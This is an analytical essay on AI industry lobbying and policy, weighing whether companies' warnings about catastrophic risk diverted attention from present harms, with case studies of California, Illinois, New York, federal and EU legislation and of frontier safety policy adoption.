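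The EU passed the Act in 2024 with its rules on discrimination and fundamental rights intact. The Commission's big push to delay and simplify those rules came in 2025, when it argued on grounds of competitiveness and red tape, two of the most common narratives in the articles that Birhane and colleagues studied. The sequence of extinction warnings followed by efforts to weaken the law is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused those efforts.

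Foundations also continued to fund critics of present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant, and gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years. That November ten American foundations announced they would spend more than $200 million on work of this kind. Foundations plan their grants months ahead, so these figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow decline.

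General interest followed a similar pattern. After the warnings of spring 2023, Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose, and several of the best-known critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a simple statistical model of the search data, interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most topics showed no clear effect.

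None of these measures can show what would have happened without the warnings, because ChatGPT was also raising interest in everything to do with AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the same point about some critics' claim that talk of extinction brought in hype and investment, which then drew attention away from current harms. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear.

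The analogy with environmental politics is inconclusive. Climate change dominates international summits even though air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. But rich countries had mostly got their own air pollution under control before they began to worry about the climate.

The claim that concern about extinction displaces attention to present harms is most plausible for people who accept the philosophy behind that concern. Müller and Spielkamp point out that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live gives a number that no present injustice can match. A foundation that reasons this way will keep choosing work on extinction risk over work on fairness, even if nobody misleads it. But most lawmakers don't allocate their time this way, and the companies also kept working on present harms.

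### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Kayser-Bril compares the AI industry to the tobacco industry. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss findings that smoking was dangerous. They decided to ask for more research rather than contest the science directly, and "more research is needed" became the industry's answer to calls for regulation. Other industries copied the tactic. Kayser-Bril reports that in litigation over addictive design in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube still argued that the evidence against the companies' products was too weak.

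He doesn't claim that AI executives do the same when they talk about extinction. He calls their strategy "radically new" because they advertise the danger of their own product. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of an accident.

That difference weakens the comparison more than he allows. Cigarette makers denied a danger that scientists had found, whereas AI executives announced one that many scientists doubted. If a cigarette company had spent the 1950s warning that its next brand might cause mass deaths, it would have been inviting regulation. Because the supposed strategy would be new, there is reason to ask for better evidence that it was a strategy.

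The tobacco comparison fits the argument about nascent science in Yew and Judge much better. When a company says that tests for dangerous abilities are too immature to write into law, it is asking for more research before regulation, as the cigarette makers did. But here the company is using doubt to delay rules on catastrophic hazards. Where AI companies follow the tobacco playbook, they can use it to avoid regulation of future harms as well as present ones.

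The evidence of intent also differs. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal papers, including a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo with the line "Doubt is our product". The emails made public through Musk's lawsuit contain nothing comparable about extinction, although nearly all of them predate 2023.

### Did the companies mean to distract?

Kayser-Bril guesses that the chief executives may have agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting in the spring of 2023, but more likely noticed how well the story worked and carried on with it. He cites Musk's record as support. Musk signed the pause letter but did not pause, and ten years earlier, according to Kayser-Bril, he had promoted the hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules in tubes, to block a high-speed railway in California.

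Musk is a weak example of someone trying to draw regulators away from present harms. He set up his own AI company, xAI, in the month the letter came out, so he may have wanted his competitors to slow down while he caught up. That motive would be cynical, but unrelated to discrimination or deepfakes. His hyperloop proposal didn't stop California's railway either, as the state began building it in 2015.

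Meta's conduct is harder to reconcile with the diversion explanation. It had billions of users and a long history of trouble with privacy, discrimination and misinformation, so it had more to gain than OpenAI or Anthropic from drawing attention away from present harms. Yet Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, urged people to focus on current problems, such as detecting AI-generated content, instead of dwelling on "speculative future risks". Meta was also late to publish a frontier safety policy.

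Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* suggests that Meta was stirring up a quarrel between campaigners to stop them from getting any regulation. The writer counts himself part of the AI safety community, which had good reason to prefer this explanation. If he is right, Meta was using present harms, not catastrophic ones, as the distraction. Which harms a company chose to talk about would then depend on which rules it most feared.

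OpenAI's treatment of its staff also fits badly with the idea that the aim was distraction. The company had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and some of those who left were worried about catastrophic risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* takes this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. A company using fear of extinction as a distraction would have had little reason to silence people spreading that fear, unless it wanted to control exactly what they said.

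Some companies may still have acted opportunistically. One think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that some companies may sincerely support regulation, but that people with more selfish goals can co-opt their positions, deliberately or by accident. That could explain how a company came to use its safety policy against legislation, but not why its researchers wrote the policy.

### Was the aim to keep competitors out?

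The claim that AI developers want regulation as a barrier to competitors comes mostly from people who want less regulation. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in AI start-ups, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture. Two years later David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

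All three had interests to protect. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, and Wei and colleagues listed LeCun's and Marc Andreessen's remarks among accusations of capture that seemed to serve the accuser. The independent experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were much less worried about barriers to entry. Only three brought up the use of AI policy to affect competition. One, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry don't apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Another thought that AI companies had no reason to build such barriers yet, because they still had to turn their products into a successful business. The third, a former congressional staffer, did think large companies might want to write their existing practices into law, which would cost them nothing extra and force competitors to catch up.

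The economist's point is strong for companies that train the largest models. Suppose, as an invented example, that complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year. That would add only 1% to the costs of a company spending $1 billion on training, and 50% to those of a start-up spending $20 million to adapt somebody else's model. But a law that applied only above a high level of spending or computing power would exempt the start-up.

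Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. If a law makes developers responsible for keeping safeguards in place, Meta could afford all the tests and still be unable to comply unless it stopped releasing its models' weights. Ng and LeCun therefore had a real conflict with anyone who wanted strict rules on dangerous capabilities, even someone with no commercial motive, such as a biosecurity researcher.

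## What have the companies asked lawmakers for?

The companies have asked for weaker rules on catastrophic hazards than their public warnings suggest. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the first major American bill on the subject, and in 2026 OpenAI backed a bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits over mass deaths. Anthropic has supported more of these rules than its competitors have, but it has also worked to soften them, and its draft federal law angered many of its allies.

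### A licence in Washington, an exemption in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of ability. The agency could take a licence away from a developer that broke its safety standards. Altman wanted tests for dangerous abilities such as self-copying, and audits by independent experts. He also asked the senators not to slow down start-ups and open-source projects.

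OpenAI had the leading model and plenty of money, so a licence requirement would have suited it if it wanted to hold back competitors. The exemption for small developers would have removed much of that advantage, although any company trying to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have needed a licence too.

A month later, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union for lighter rules. The EU was negotiating its AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and policing. Some drafts would have treated general-purpose models as high-risk regardless of how they were used. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though customers might use it in high-risk ways. The final Act mostly follows this approach and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Eight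 days after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he took this back within two days.

This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted lighter duties on present harms while asking for strict rules on future ones. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI used the future harms to get those lighter duties, because the company made its case in Brussels eight months before the Senate hearing, by arguing about which uses of a model were risky.

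### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature took up SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that dealt almost entirely with catastrophe. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to harms such as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

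OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, though companies that wanted lawmakers to concentrate on speculative catastrophes would have had reason to support it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Two former OpenAI employees replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

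Anthropic asked for changes to the bill that would limit the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had happened. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. Legislators accepted many of these requests, and Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he did not fully endorse it. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his own company, xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

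The opposition to SB 1047 is strong evidence against the barrier explanation, because OpenAI and Google sold access to closed models and could easily afford the audits, but still fought the bill. It is weaker evidence against diversion, because a company that used catastrophe as a distraction would want only light rules on catastrophic risks. Still, if the distraction led to such bills, the companies had to spend money and lose goodwill to defeat them.

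Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, was much less demanding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, but not to hire auditors. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, and Newsom signed it later that month.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In October Nathan Calvin, who had worked on the bill for the advocacy group Encode, revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said the subpoena was part of its legal fight with Musk, whom it suspected of funding its critics.

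### New York, Congress and preemption

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained at the time that it was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. The original version required independent audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the weakened act in December, OpenAI and Anthropic supported it and were also asking for a federal law.

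The companies have disagreed more about preemption. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. Google also asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. That spring, Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei objected that this was too long given how fast the technology was advancing, and that it could leave nobody overseeing AI, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He proposed a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed freeze.

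A general freeze would have blocked state laws on deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots as well as laws on catastrophe. Support for broad preemption is better evidence for the diversion explanation than any speech about extinction, because preemption would have protected companies from new state rules on present harms. But OpenAI and Google argued for it mainly by citing competition with China and the burden of inconsistent state rules, rather than extinction risk.

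In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower draft. It would have required safety audits and incident reports, and overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to accept preemption of state laws. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that Trahan joined him because of the announcement of what Claude Mythos Preview could do in cyberattacks.

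OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Eight days later, Anthropic urged Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026).

### Money for candidates

Between January and September 2025, federal lobbying cost OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company a combined $50 million, by the campaign group Issue One's figures, which Tolomia (2026) cited in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. That total covers all their lobbying, so it doesn't show how much concerned AI safety.

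The industry's political committees have more specific aims. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes what it considers excessive state regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to support candidates friendly to AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

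Brockman gave his own money, so his donations don't necessarily represent OpenAI's policy. But they put him on the same side as Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 had accused large AI companies of wanting a government-protected cartel. If OpenAI's leaders had wanted one, Brockman, the company's president, probably wouldn't have paid to defeat the legislator who wrote a law that applied only to the largest developers.

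### Words and lobbying compared

| Company | What its leaders have said about catastrophe | What it has sought on catastrophic risk | What it has sought on present harms and state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement and called for licences | Opposed SB 1047; backed SB 3444, then disavowed its liability shield; backed SB 315 | Lighter EU duties for general-purpose models; federal preemption |
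| Anthropic | Amodei signed the extinction statement | Amendments to SB 1047; SB 53 and SB 315; a federal law of its own design | Child-safety plans in SB 3261; no ten-year freeze on state laws |
| Google | Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement | Opposed SB 1047 | Federal preemption of state rules on frontier models |
| Meta | Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg played the danger down | Opposed SB 1047; refused to sign the EU's code of practice | Election of candidates friendly to AI |
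| xAI | Musk has warned of it for years | Musk backed SB 1047; the company signed the safety chapter of the EU's code | Refused the code's copyright and transparency chapters; sued over a California law on disclosing training data |

xAI's record comes closest to fitting the diversion explanation. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while Meta refused to sign. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risks, and called the copyright rules an overreach. But Musk was warning about extinction years before he had an AI company to protect from copyright claims, so he didn't invent the fear for that purpose.

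### OpenAI and the Illinois liability shield

The companies' positions became clearest in Illinois. In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a CBRN weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be criminal if a person did it. To qualify, a developer had to meet three conditions:

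- it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly
- it had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- it had published a report on the model's safety tests at the time of release

The developer could skip both documents for a new model if it expected no material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also comply by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked California for nearly the same arrangement the year before.

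Injured people in the United States can normally sue a company for negligence. They must prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm, but not that anyone knew of the danger. Courts apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, which means the company pays even if it was careful. Recklessness is much harder to prove than negligence, because the company must have been aware of a serious risk and ignored it.

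Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, and 300 people die. The developer followed its published protocol, but its safety filter had a fault that a competent engineer would have noticed. Under ordinary law, the families could sue for negligence, though they might struggle to prove that the attack would have failed without the model. Under SB 3444, they would lose unless they could show that the company had known about such a danger and disregarded it. The bill would not protect the developer if the same attack killed or injured only 40 people and did little property damage, so the developer would have better legal protection after the larger disaster.

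Two legal scholars criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that it set the bar for developers "very low", since companies that do something highly dangerous are typically liable even when they aren't at fault. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible". He wasn't neutral, having helped to write bills that would increase developers' liability, but the comparison with other industries supports him.

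Nuclear operators are strictly liable for accidents and pay into shared insurance pools, which covered about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, according to PPC Land (2026). The government limits the operators' liability but also regulates their reactors in detail. SB 3444 would have limited AI companies' liability without comparable regulation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI suggested requiring AI companies to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the risks realistically.

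OpenAI testified for the bill. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people use the technology. According to a Wired article quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that could have made AI companies liable, so supporting one to reduce their liability was a new step.

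The backlash led OpenAI to change course. In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, quoted by Miller, that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety, and that people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement.

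The text of the bill makes this hard to believe. Under SB 3444, developers would have had to publish a protocol or a test report only if they wanted the shield, so without the shield there would have been almost nothing left to support. OpenAI may have cared most about the clauses that replaced state rules with federal or European ones, but those clauses also worked by giving developers the shield.

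Cunningham told Politico in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. SB 3444 never came to a vote. On 22 May the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### What a shield for catastrophes means for the diversion argument

Illinois's SB 3444 would have shielded AI developers from liability for catastrophic harms, but not from claims over defamation, discrimination or injury to individual users. A family whose child had died after talking to a chatbot could have sued as before. The simplest version of the diversion argument, that companies raise catastrophic risks to escape lawsuits over present harms, therefore can't explain the bill. A company with that aim would have asked for protection from those lawsuits.

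It also casts doubt on the premise that speculative harms cost companies nothing. OpenAI would have had little reason to support protection from liability for a biological attack if it thought there was almost no chance of such a lawsuit. Its models were far more capable in 2026 than in 2023, when it wrote its first framework, so the liability had probably become a more serious concern.

SB 3444 would still have been a clear example of corrosive capture, the kind that weakens rules, if it had passed with OpenAI's help. Its liability shield would also have favoured large companies, because it covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A start-up with a smaller model would have faced the ordinary law of negligence.

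The bill also fits the belief explanation poorly. Someone who feared a catastrophe would want developers to have every reason to prevent one, including the prospect of ruinous damages. SB 3444 didn't require testing either, which a sincere executive could argue matters more than liability because a lawsuit is useless after a pandemic.

### The bills that Anthropic supported

Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told Munis that a good transparency law should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This matched Anthropic's position in 2024, when it wanted California to rely more on liability after a disaster and less on enforcement beforehand. OpenAI, by contrast, had opposed California's advance rules and now supported removing much of the liability.

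Anthropic instead backed Illinois's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have required large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks and undergo yearly audits, and barred them from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". It also addressed present harm to children. Companies whose popular chatbots children were likely to use would have had to publish child-safety plans and report deaths and injuries to the state's attorney general.

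Under SB 3261, only the attorney general could seek penalties, which would be capped at $1 million for a large frontier developer and $50,000 for a chatbot provider. The bill gives injured families no new right to sue. Munis wrote that it would make developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, but the text contains no such rule.

Anthropic's support for SB 3261 counts against the idea that the company wanted lawmakers to ignore present harms. But Anthropic had fairly little to lose by supporting the bill. The child-safety rules would probably have burdened OpenAI more, because OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT, while Anthropic requires its users to be adults.

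Neither bill passed. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who had sponsored SB 3261, moved her support to a negotiated bill, SB 315, because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the talks, according to Capitol News Illinois. SB 315 left out the child-safety plans, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) does not include the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315.

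TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still objected to the audits because there were no national standards for auditors to apply. Anthropic, a state agency, Senate Republicans and the campaign group Secure AI requested further amendments, which clarified who could be an auditor and moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028 (CNHI, *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July with Anthropic's representatives present.

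Illinois's SB 315 covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that these companies must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and commission an independent audit every year from 2028. Illinois is the first state to require annual audits. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has kept its own promises. Scott Wisor of Secure AI pointed out that a company could follow its plan perfectly and still release something dangerous.

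The law treats liability very differently than SB 3444 does. Only the attorney general can sue for a violation of the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But section 30 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* preserves all "rights or remedies under existing law", so the families in the earlier example could still sue for negligence and might be able to use a critical audit report as evidence.

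OpenAI accepted yearly audits when it endorsed SB 315, though it had opposed them in California two years earlier. It may have changed its mind, or decided that a law limited to the company's own published promises was the best it could get. It endorsed the bill the same week it disavowed the shield, when it needed to look responsible.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay dangerous models. The rules would have applied to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if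 they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would inspect the companies' models and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal court in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency could do so.

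The threshold's figures come from California's law, and any numerical threshold has cases just below it, so TechSpot was a little unfair to mock this one for apparently tolerating 49 deaths. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. If an evaluator found that a new model gives novices reliable help with a pathogen, but nobody was known to be planning an attack, Commerce might be unable to prove that deaths were imminent until it was too late. Anthropic's own policy is more cautious than its draft bill, which would have required the government to prove a danger. In 2025 the company activated stronger safeguards because it could not rule out a danger.

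Critics also objected to other parts of the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also required the court to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

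The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, and its representatives had attended the signing of SB 315 three months earlier. State legislatures and courts would have lost the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

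Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The company has since told lawmakers it will rewrite that part, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The draft fits poorly with the belief explanation, which predicts that a company afraid of catastrophe will accept limits on its own next model. Anthropic accepted the principle but made the limit difficult to use. Hashim thought business interests had won out over safety, but also that the company was protecting itself from an unpredictable administration that had already targeted it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a lack of enforcement against everyone. That fear would explain why Anthropic wanted a judge involved,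 but not why evaluators should certify themselves.

However, Anthropic's draft, the only bill it wrote itself, doesn't support the claim that the company used catastrophic risk to get rid of rules on present harms. The draft would override state laws on catastrophic risk but leave those on child safety and civil rights in force.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a bill under which the government could block an unsafe model and the developer would have to go to court to overturn the decision (Stan, 2026). Unnamed sources told Punchbowl News that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold, as Newsquawk (2026) relayed. Anthropic's own draft makes it more likely that the company wanted a weaker bill than a stronger one.

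### Lawsuits by injured users

The companies have contested liability for present harms mostly in court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. More families sued that November. Earlier, a Georgia judge had ruled for OpenAI in a suit that the radio host Mark Walters brought over a false statement ChatGPT made about him.

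These cases are weak evidence of why the companies adopted policies on catastrophe, because almost any company will defend itself when sued. But they show that the policies did not protect OpenAI in court.

California's legislature passed bills on both catastrophic risks and present harms. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. Unlike SB 53, it lets injured users sue. On the same day, he vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots, saying it might amount to a ban on teenagers using them. Technology trade groups had opposed that bill, and they won by arguing about the bill itself, without relying on fears of catastrophe.

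### Europe's delay of its high-risk rules

The outcome that best fits the diversion argument came in Europe. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, include many of its rules against discrimination and were due to begin in August 2026. That July, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which include managing the risk of catastrophe, had already begun in 2025.

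In June 2025 CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, urged EU leaders to pause the AI Act. A week later more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The European Commission at first refused, but in November it proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems.

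But the European companies had asked to postpone the rules on general-purpose models too, and got a delay only for the high-risk rules. The Commission had a practical reason to delay those, since the technical standards companies needed to comply with them were late. The high-risk rules fall mainly on businesses that sell or use products such as hiring software, so OpenAI and Anthropic had less to gain from the delay than many companies that had never warned about extinction. The same amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, a present harm that the original Act had not prohibited.

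## Why did some companies adopt catastrophic-risk policies before others?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first three frontier safety policies. All three had some of the strongest models in the world and senior people who had feared a catastrophe for years. Most other companies waited until governments gave them a deadline. This order is strong evidence against the diversion explanation, but we can't easily use it to separate the effect of fear from the effect of strong models. A few cases that fit the pattern less neatly, such as xAI and Meta, are more useful for that.

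### The order of adoption

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frontier safety policies that 12 companies had published by December 2025. The table gives the date of each company's first policy and the hazards METR found in the versions it compared. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its policy a year later, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists the hazards that policy covers.

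| Company | First policy | Hazards covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Meta | February 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
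| Microsoft | February 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | February 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| DeepSeek | December 2026 | Biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
| Z.ai and Alibaba | None by July 2026 | |

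The other five policies in METR's comparison came from the coding start-up Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, the Canadian developer Cohere and the chip-maker Nvidia. Eleven of the 12 policies cover biological weapons, and eight cover self-improvement, self-copying or some other loss of control, the dangers closest to the old fear of runaway AI.

The companies agreed less about what should happen after a bad test result. All 12 policies describe safeguards for released models, some kind of oversight and a plan for updates. But METR found conditions for halting a release in only nine, and for halting development in eight. Amazon's and xAI's policies had no conditions for halting development.

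### What each explanation predicted

The next table sets the main companies beside three measures. The entries are rough judgements about late 2023, when the first two policies appeared.

| Company | Founders or senior staff who feared catastrophe | Exposure to liability for present harms | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Many, including the chief executive | Low, with few consumers | Close to the best |
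| OpenAI | Several, with mixed motives | Moderate and rising | The best |
| Google DeepMind | Two of its three founders still there | High, through Google | Close to the best |
| Meta | Few, and its chief AI scientist scoffed | Very high | Best open-weight model, but behind |
| Microsoft | Few | High | Relied mostly on OpenAI's |
| Amazon | Few | High | Behind, though it was investing in Anthropic |
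| xAI | Elon Musk | Low | New and behind |
| DeepSeek | None known | Low | Just starting |

The diversion explanation fits the order of adoption worst. It predicts that the companies with the most to lose over present harms, Meta and Google, would adopt policies first. Google came third, and Meta published its policy nearly 17 months after Anthropic, which had less to lose than almost anyone. OpenAI fits somewhat better, since it was already facing defamation and copyright lawsuits when it published its framework.

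According to the barrier explanation, market leaders with closed models should have moved first. The three earliest adopters did keep their weights closed, and Meta, which released its weights, was late. But Anthropic, one of the three, was a challenger rather than the market leader. Microsoft and Amazon also sold access to closed models and could easily have paid for tests that a start-up couldn't afford, yet they moved no sooner than Meta.

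The capability explanation fits the broad order of adoption, because the three companies with the best models published the first three policies. It fits the details less well, because OpenAI published its framework 16 months after it finished training GPT-4, and Anthropic, whose best model was weaker, had already adopted a policy by then.

The belief explanation also correctly predicts the first three companies to adopt policies, and it explains why Anthropic did so before OpenAI. It doesn't explain why xAI wasn't among the first three, since its founder had warned about extinction for longer than most of his competitors.

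### Separating fear from capability

The first three companies to adopt catastrophic-risk policies had both worried founders and strong models, probably not by chance. People who expected AI to become extremely powerful had more reason to start an ambitious laboratory and more reason to fear what it might build. To tell whether the founders' worry or the models' strength led to early adoption, we have to look at companies that had only one of the two.

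In July 2024 Meta released a version of Llama that competed with the best closed models on many benchmarks, while its leaders still played down existential risk. Meta did not publish a catastrophic-risk policy until seven months later, which suggests that having a strong model was not enough to produce one. METR lists Meta among the organisations that had assessed biological risks, so the company seems to have been willing to run tests before it was willing to say what result would make it stop.

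xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was worried about catastrophic risks, but the company published only a draft policy in February 2025 and a final version that August. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine developers, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about releases. Musk's foundation had funded the institute, so favouritism towards his competitors is unlikely to explain the poor grade. One worried owner evidently isn't enough to make a company adopt a policy early. Anthropic had a group of founders who shared the fear, and their friends outside the company had already designed a suitable rule.

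Magic's example slightly supports the view that companies adopted these policies because they believed in the risks. Although its models were never among the strongest, it published a policy in 2024 and promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities before releasing a frontier coding model. The dangers it listed included self-copying. But such a promise requires very little of a start-up while it has no such model.

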